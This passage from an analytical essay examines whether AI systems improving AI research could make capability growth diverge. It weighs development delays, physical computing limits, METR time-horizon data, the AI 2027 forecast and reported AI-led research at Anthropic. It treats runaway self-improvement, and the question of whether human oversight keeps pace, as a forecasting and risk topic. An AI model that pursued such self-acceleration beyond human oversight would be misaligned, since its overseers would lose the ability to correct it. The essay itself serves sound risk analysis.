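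The history of chips gives little support to the idea that rounds of improvement keep getting shorter. New generations of transistors came faster from the 1990s but slowed down again after 2012. People did that work, so we can't tell from it how fast machines could do it, but a chip has to go through the same factory whoever designed it.

### Does overlapping work avoid the problem?

Companies start new projects before old ones end, and research goes on every day, so Ord's rounds might seem an artificial way to divide a continuous process.

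Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, examined a model in which research never pauses but new systems take time to deploy. At any moment, the AI systems doing the research are those of D months earlier:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t−D))^λ

A(t−D) is the level D months ago, λ and β have the same meanings as in Jones's equation, and c and k are constants. During the first D months, only systems from before the start do research, so the amount of research is finite. Since ideas also get harder to find, A can rise only to a finite level in that time. That level limits research in the next D months, so A stays finite then too, and the same holds for every later period. Li and colleagues conclude that any fixed delay, however short, prevents divergence whatever the value of r.

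Growth can still be extremely fast. When r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows exponentially, so A itself grows as a double exponential. With a delay of three months and the r of about 1.4 that Chan and colleagues used, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth has settled into this pattern, a system that has doubled ten times will have doubled twenty times about 6.4 months later, and forty times about 6.4 months after that.

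Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same speed limit in a different way. He takes a small gain in research ability and the gain it leads to one development cycle later, and calls the ratio of the second to the first the reproduction number, R, as epidemiologists do for infections. R depends on how strong the feedback is relative to how quickly research gets harder, so it plays the same role as r. More money or more researchers can make gains grow faster, but never at a rate above ln(R)/τ, where τ is the length of the development cycle. Only a shorter cycle or a higher R can raise that limit.

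Overlapping projects don't shorten the cycle. Suppose ten teams each need three months to turn an improvement into a working system, and they start nine days apart. The company then releases a new system every nine days, but what the first team learns still takes three months to reach the systems that do the research, so the delay in Li and colleagues' equation remains three months.

Their proof doesn't apply if some of the feedback has no delay, which might nearly be true of small software changes. To cover that case, suppose a share s of the feedback acts at once and the rest after a delay of D, so that A(t)^(sλ) × A(t−D)^((1−s)λ) replaces the delayed term in the equation. Within any stretch of D months the delayed part is finite, so only the immediate part can cause divergence, which happens if s × r is above 1. With an r of 1.4, the immediate share must exceed about 71%. If Ord is right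 that quick loops affect only a tiny part of what makes AI research better, the share is well below that.

All feedback takes some time, but a loop whose rounds could shrink to seconds would follow a diverging curve over a wide range of growth. If the first round took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before, round times would reach about one second after 26 halvings. If each round also doubled A, a diverging curve would describe the process well while A grew about 67-million-fold.

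### How high are the physical ceilings?

Besides the limit that a minimum round time puts on how fast A can grow, physics limits how large A can get, at least when A measures computing. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, considers these physical limits so high that a model of long-term trends can ignore them. In his example, processor performance doubles every 18 months for ten years, until AI matches human engineers, and progress diverges about 2.2 years later. His model has no round time. If each round took three months, only eight full rounds would fit into those 2.2 years, so growth would depart from his curve long before reaching any physical limit.

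Three limits are well known:

- In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which at room temperature is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card uses about 5 × 10^−12 joules per calculation. If each calculation erased only the 32 bits of its result, the minimum would be about 60 million times lower, which leaves 26 doublings. Colder chips would have a lower minimum, and so in theory would circuits that never erase anything.
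- Hans Bremermann calculated in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second.
- Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, derived a limit from energy. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is a constant of quantum physics. If a computer could use the entire energy of its mass, each kilogram would allow 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, or four times Bremermann's figure.

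An RTX 4090 weighs about two kilograms, so it is roughly 120 doublings short of Lloyd's limit. The exact number depends on how many elementary operations make up one calculation, but the uncertainty is only about ten doublings. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated an even higher ceiling of about 10^120 operations for all the matter in the universe since time began, which is only about 400 doublings of a single operation.

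How long a technology takes to reach its ceiling depends on the doubling time. In the steady case in the table below, every doubling takes two years. In the other cases, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, until the doubling time reaches the minimum.

| Doublings to the ceiling | Steady two years | Halving, no minimum | Halving, one-month minimum | Halving, three-month minimum |
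|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 years | Just under 4 years | 4.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 26 (Landauer) | 52 years | Just under 4 years | 5.6 years | 9.3 years |
| 120 (Lloyd) | 240 years | Just under 4 years | 13.5 years | 33 years |

If the ceiling is N doublings away, steady progress at two years per doubling reaches it in 2N years. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the last, with no minimum, reaching the ceiling takes less than four years for any N. With a one-month minimum, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a total of 46.5 months. The sixth would otherwise take about three weeks, so it and every later doubling take a month.

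A one-month minimum for each doubling rules out divergence. It adds only a few months to the time needed to reach a ceiling ten doublings away, but it matters a great deal if the ceiling is 120 doublings away. People who expect a low ceiling therefore have less reason to care whether the underlying curve diverges. The length of the minimum matters more, because if each doubling needed a year of factory work, even the ten-doubling ceiling would be 11 years away.

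Ord lists several limits that progress might reach long before Lloyd's. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of a given amount of computing. Training data may lack information that a system needs, especially knowledge that people don't write down. An AI system could also be too limited at the start to get far. He objects to the assumption that an intelligence explosion would end only at perfect intelligence, since it might stop well below that.

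### How a diverging curve turns over

Putting a minimum round time and a ceiling together, Ord describes a plausible explosion in four phases:

1. People do the research, and growth is exponential at its usual pace.
2. AI systems take over more and more of the work, and the generation time falls towards machine speeds. Growth is superexponential.
3. The generation time can't fall any further, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
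4. Growth slows as the technology approaches its ceiling, and the curve levels off.

The one-month column above is an example. Each doubling takes two years at first, doublings speed up for just under four years, and then they come every month, which multiplies the technology by about 4,000 a year until it reaches the ceiling. A model that diverges could describe the speed-up well even though the growth itself never diverges.

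The third phase is exponential only if every round multiplies A by the same factor. If each round added a fixed amount, growth would become linear. If better systems multiplied A by a larger factor each round, growth would be superexponential, as in Li and colleagues' model when r is above 1. Ord mentions that other versions are possible, but his steady, fast exponential depends on gains that stay proportional to A.

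He also warns that an explosion can be dangerous without changing the shape of the curve. If AI systems merely made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that AI systems improving AI systems probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, stressing the word "probably".

A ceiling might give very little warning. Take the hyperbola with p = 2 and subtract a drag term, as in an S-curve:

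dA/dt = kA² − kA³/K

The growth rate is kA(1 − A/K), which rises until the technology level A reaches half its ceiling K and then falls, whereas on an ordinary S-curve the growth rate falls from the beginning. If the ceiling is a thousand times the starting level, growth that starts at 35% a year speeds up to about 8,750% a year before it begins to slow.

Burtsev models a more gradual end, in which research keeps getting harder until capability reaches a ceiling. He measures capability on a logarithmic scale, with the present at 0 and the ceiling at 1. In his illustrative setting, difficulty is 2 at the start, 4 at the halfway point and 10 at 0.8. If the strength of the feedback stays at 5, the reproduction number starts at 2.5 and falls to 1 when capability reaches 0.6. Gains then stop amplifying themselves, with 40% of the logarithmic distance to the ceiling left. A scientific breakthrough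 could raise the ceiling and start another run.

People could also prevent divergence deliberately. Li and colleagues calculate what would happen if a company moved a growing share of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. With the same r of about 1.4 and no delay, diverting 47% of them at ten times today's ability and 85% at a thousand times would turn divergence into exponential growth. Diverting a constant share would only delay divergence. If half the researchers were diverted from the start, it would take about 2.6 times as long. Li and colleagues add that slowing capabilities doesn't guarantee that oversight will keep up, because that depends on how quickly safety research progresses.

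### When only the measure becomes infinite

Physical quantities have ceilings, but a measure such as the mean time between failures can become infinite without breaking any of them. Suppose an AI system completes 90% of its tasks correctly, and this figure rises by one percentage point a month until it reaches 100% after ten months. The average number of tasks between failures starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. It equals 100 divided by the number of months left, which is the hyperbola with p = 2.

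Ord compares this singularity with one in the physics of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations contain an infinity at a black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. Other coordinates remove it, but no coordinates remove the infinity at the centre.

The mean time between failures can become infinite even if rounds never get shorter, because the round that eliminates the last cause of failure adds an infinite amount to it. Step 1 of the proof assumes that every round adds a finite amount, so the theorem applies only to measures that no single improvement can make infinite.

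Taking the logarithm of a measure never removes a divergence, although it can turn superexponential growth into exponential growth. But one measure can diverge while a related one stays bounded. The mean time between failures can go to infinity, for example, but reliability can't exceed 100%. Similarly, an AI system's efficiency at the tasks it can already do might rise without limit while its range of abilities barely changed. Ord thinks this could happen in areas where there is no clean way to score answers, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable results. He groups the time horizon with the mean time between failures, since an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of task, not unlimited intelligence.

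### What measurements can settle

The blow-up condition involves f(A) at every level up to infinity, which nobody can measure. Suppose f(A) equals A² up to a billion times the present level and a billion times A beyond it. Every measurement within that range would point to divergence, but growth would then become exponential and A would never reach infinity. Conversely, if f(A) equals A up to a billion and A² after that, A would diverge after decades of steady growth.

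Rising growth rates aren't enough for divergence either. Ord's example is a measure, A, that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would grow more than a thousandfold in a year but never diverge. Ord therefore considers returns to research above 1 only limited evidence for divergence. He would also look at how the returns are changing, and at how fast and how far the generation time can fall.

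Even an observer who knew the right equation would have trouble predicting the date of divergence. Li and colleagues model improvements as arriving at random times, at a rate that rises with A, and leave out the delay. Whether growth diverges still depends on r being above 1, but the randomness makes the date uncertain, and this uncertainty stays just as large relative to the time left as the date approaches. Suppose each improvement doubles the software, the next doubling is expected to take 4.5 months, and the other values are those of Chan and colleagues. The average time left is then 19 months, but the middle 90% of outcomes run from about 10 to 32 months. A response that takes a year to prepare would have to begin while the next doubling is still expected to take at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time.

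Detecting the acceleration takes time too. Li and colleagues consider a favourable case in which an observer knows the starting pace, sees every improvement, and only has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating at a known rate. With the same values, their formula implies that the observer needs about eight or nine doublings to be right 95% of the time. By then only about a tenth of the original expected wait is left. If progress comes in many small improvements, the observer can tell earlier. Li and colleagues emphasise that these are illustrations, not forecasts. A real observer would know much less.

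Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later training on tasks with checkable answers. Companies already know when a training run begins and ends, so generation times should be easier to measure than the returns to research.

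## Do recent AI trends point to divergence?

AI companies rarely publish their generation times, so anyone looking for divergence has to infer it from how capable models are at release. The best-known record of this is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It describes how hard a task the model can manage, and METR (2026) warns against reading it as the time an AI system can work alone.

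### Three doubling times from one record

In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models, using 228 tasks instead of the earlier 170. The doubling time depends on the year in which the fit begins:

| Fit starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A diverging curve would give shorter doubling times the later the fit started, because its growth rate keeps rising. Two exponentials, the second faster than the first, would do the same until the fit started after the break between them. From then on, the doubling time would stay the same.

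The two columns also differ, although they cover nearly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks.

In March, METR (2026) corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. METR's figures double about six times between GPT-4o in 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If the newest figure falls by 20% and the oldest doesn't change, the total rise shrinks by a third of a doubling, and the doubling time lengthens from 89 days to about 94.

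A larger problem is that the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. No task takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more. For the rest it relied on estimates, which are typically within a factor of four of the truth. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to be ones whose length was overestimated, so the best models' horizons are probably too long. METR's rough correction lowers them by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

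When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks, small choices of method can change the estimate a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but this fell to about 7 without the 15% of tasks that are public. It also fell to 9 hours when METR counted the model as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes, because the better record on easy tasks let the fitted curve drop more steeply. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks anything above 16 hours as unreliable, so if the trend really was bending upwards in 2026, it would have passed the range that METR can measure.

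### A hyperbola, a break or a change of method?

The scale used to measure time horizons may itself make the trend curve. METR's model assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this mostly holds, but that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

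The leading models crossed this easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Their horizons would have risen sharply even if the underlying ability had improved at a constant pace. If this explains much of the speed-up, the doubling time should lengthen again once models are past the stretch.

Errors in the human times seem less able to explain it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about those times through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested bias is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could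 change the doubling time.

If the break is real, it also has an obvious candidate cause. From late 2024, companies trained models to work through a problem in writing before answering it, and used much more computing for this. On three measures of ability, Epoch AI got the best fit from two separate straight lines, one for these "reasoning" models and one for the others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than the others. Several curves with a smooth bend fit nearly as well on individual measures, and a fourth measure showed no acceleration.

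*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) replaced METR's task set in November with one that has much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, says horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, compared with 89 days in January. The previous change of tasks shifted the doubling time by about as much, so the increase isn't evidence of a slowdown, but hyperbolic growth should have made the doubling time shorter.

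### The AI Futures curve

Some forecasters assume a trend that diverges. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. One of the curves behind its forecast assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take 89, 80.1, 72.1, 64.9 days and so on. The sum of this series is its first term divided by the fraction lost each time, or 89/0.1 = 890 days. Counting from January 2026, the horizon would become infinite in July 2028. This is hyperbolic growth, dA/dt = kA^p with p at about 1.15. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes.

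| Time horizon | Doublings needed | At a steady 89 days each | With each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.0 | 442 days | 363 days |
| One working year | 8.6 | 761 days | 528 days |
| 100 working years | 15.2 | 1,352 days | 710 days |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 890 days |

The two curves are hard to tell apart for the first year. The time to divergence depends heavily on the assumed 10%, since 5% would move it to 1,780 days and 15% would move it to 593.

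The forecasters' case for a shrinking doubling time was mainly about skills. Someone who can finish a one-day project may lack the planning needed for a two-day one, but someone who can run a one-year project probably has nearly everything needed for a two-year one. If models pick up such skills at a steady rate, each doubling should come sooner than the last. If an AI system ever matches people at tasks of every length, its horizon must be infinite from then on. Ord points out that this infinity is a property of the measure.

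In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique of the forecast. One objection was that the curve hardly depends on how good the models are now. The date of infinity depends only on the current doubling time and the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the table started from one second instead of 320 minutes, the horizon would still become infinite after 890 days, and would reach a working month only 13 months later than shown. Because such different starting points give similar results, the forecast mostly reflects its own assumption. titotal also argued that neither theory nor METR's past data gave the curve much support.

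Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied that some of the criticisms were right and that the group would revise the model. He defended the accelerating curve as a judgement about how skills build up, which fitting past data could not justify on its own.

titotal's objection about the starting point still seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, but the one about past data is weaker for a curve anchored to METR's January figures. Run backwards from Claude Opus 4.5, a curve with 10% shrinkage reaches GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in mid-2023, about three and a half months after GPT-4 came out. It reaches two seconds, METR's original estimate for GPT-2, in mid-2018, about seven months before GPT-2. A steady 89 days would put the two seconds in 2022. METR did find that an exponential fitted its data for 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. But the simplest hyperbola halves its doubling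 time at every step, and rejecting that wouldn't rule out one that loses a tenth.

Early checks of the *AI 2027* curve against new models gave mixed results. On that curve, the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, reaches 4 hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 scored 25 minutes that August, a commenter in the thread under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called it strong evidence against the curve. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours on METR's chart early in 2026, as the technology writer Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, so the curve's date was only a few months too early.

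The November update allows a test over a longer period. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a constant doubling time of 89 days would have given a 50% horizon of 48 hours by then, and a shrinking doubling time would have given 66 hours. If Faisal's description means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the constant doubling time is closer, but METR's margins of error are often a factor of two in each direction, so either could be right.

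### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids relying on a single task set by combining scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so linear growth in the index means exponential growth in the horizon.

Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. Fifteen points correspond to three doublings, so 15 points a year means one doubling every four months, close to METR's own figure.

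This is a change of pace followed by more than two years of steady growth, which is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures curve. If the horizon had been doubling every four months in September 2024, and each doubling had then taken 10% less time than the last, the index would have been rising by about 37 points a year by September 2026. A gentler acceleration would still fit. If each doubling had taken 1% less time than the last, the index would have sped up only from 15 points a year to about 16, which is too small a change to see in the scores.

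Growth can also appear to accelerate when two steady trends are added together. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Over the same period, OpenAI grew 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate approaches 10-fold a year and levels off.

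OpenAI has published its own series, which measures how well its models predict unseen text after their initial training alone. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads it as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. The series leaves out the gains from reasoning training over that period. Ord suspects that the shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the test text was limited. Even if the shape is real, a flat period followed by rapid improvement looks more like a break in the trend than a hyperbola.

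### Is AI speeding up its own research?

AI scores can accelerate for many reasons, such as more spending, but divergence requires improvements in AI to feed back into AI research. Anthropic publishes the most direct measure of this feedback. In September 2026 it reported that Claude, its family of models, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company also reported finding no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

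Outside researchers soon reached a higher figure. Between August and October, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

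The gap between "no sustained doubling" and "about twice" is smaller than it sounds. Anthropic's own estimate in September was at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 1.7 times from a later Anthropic document, and says METR's number is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

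Several things could make the figure too high:

- METR conceded that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would flatter whatever followed.
- The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Naam thinks much of the rise was Anthropic catching up with its rivals.
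- Spending rose too. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI.
- One large jump may do a lot of the work. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits quite well.

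Outsiders can't weigh these explanations properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping other companies go faster, and wrote that AI is speeding up the research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In informal polls, employees with the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. If they held for the whole company, progress would have sped up far more than twofold.

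In Moravec's mixed case, the pace reaches twice its old level when machines contribute as much as people, and growth diverges one ordinary doubling time later. If METR is right that AI has doubled the pace, a doubling time of four months would put the divergence in early 2027. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar extrapolation, saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year (quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). But Moravec's equation leaves out rising difficulty, tasks left to people and delays between rounds, any of which can turn a doubled pace into a one-time gain.

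In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, even though it found that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and does little research alone. METR didn't see evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about this several times over eleven weeks.

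A loop can speed up research without sustaining itself. The rule for thinking and fixed equipment also applies to AI systems and people, so when σ is 1, growth diverges only if the AI share of research multiplied by r is above 1. With the r of 1.4 that Chan and colleagues used, a share of 26% gives 0.36, and the share would have to pass 71% for growth to diverge. The 26% may overstate the AI share, because "leading" a piece of work isn't the same as doing all of it. It may also understate the share by leaving out AI assistance on the remaining work.

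Cunningham and colleagues reached much the same position in September 2026, judging that the feedback loops in AI research were still too weak to sustain themselves but were getting stronger. METR's report, published two months later, may shift that judgement but doesn't contradict it, because a loop can double the pace and still be too weak to sustain itself.

The forecasters who changed their predictions after METR's report relied largely on how quickly the share might rise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading research by mid-2027, and perhaps nearly all of it by the end of that year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that others are treating a possibility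 as the baseline. Six months of data from one company, rated by its own models, are weak evidence for any of these dates.

### Real research tasks

Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can check, and much of research isn't like that. OpenAI reported how often its models succeeded at real tasks inside the company, by task length, for each month from January to July 2026, and later extended the series. Google published a similar chart for one period. Naam used this data to work out that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the Epoch index would have given task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* curve would have given lengths more than 100 times as long.

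A lower level is weak evidence about the shape of the curve. A hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings, and if one series stays a fixed multiple below another, both have the same doubling time. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. In September he had interpreted the earlier months as flat.

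This is the best available evidence against rapid feedback, since these are the tasks that would have to speed up. But researchers probably give a model harder tasks as it improves, which would hold the success rate down. Naam adjusted for ambiguous and impossible requests, but an adjustment can't fully correct for a change in what researchers ask for.

METR's November update also suggests that models are weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research requires choosing what to study and only people can do that well, the loop could still have an upper limit even if progress on checkable tasks continued exponentially.

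### AI in chip design

Hardware has the highest measured returns to research, and engineers have used AI to design chips for several years. In 2021 Google described a program that arranges the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. Google has used the method for several generations of its own AI chips. Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method in 2023 and found that older software often did as well or better. Google replied that the team hadn't trained the program properly. Nvidia said its 2022 Hopper chips contained nearly 13,000 circuits designed by AI, some of them a quarter smaller than conventional software could make them. In 2025 Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a system that rewrites and tests code, to remove unneeded parts from an arithmetic circuit for a future chip.

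None of this has visibly changed the pace. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the performance per dollar of AI chips had been improving by about 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. The halving times Coyle and Hampton measured lengthened after 2015, and the density gains TSMC reports for its recent generations are small by 1990s standards. AI tools might have prevented a sharper slowdown, but we can't tell that from the record.

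The tools speed up only the design stage. If they cut two months from a two-year cycle, new generations would arrive about 9% faster. If design took half the cycle and AI eliminated it, the pace would double once, but each generation would still take as long as manufacturing does.
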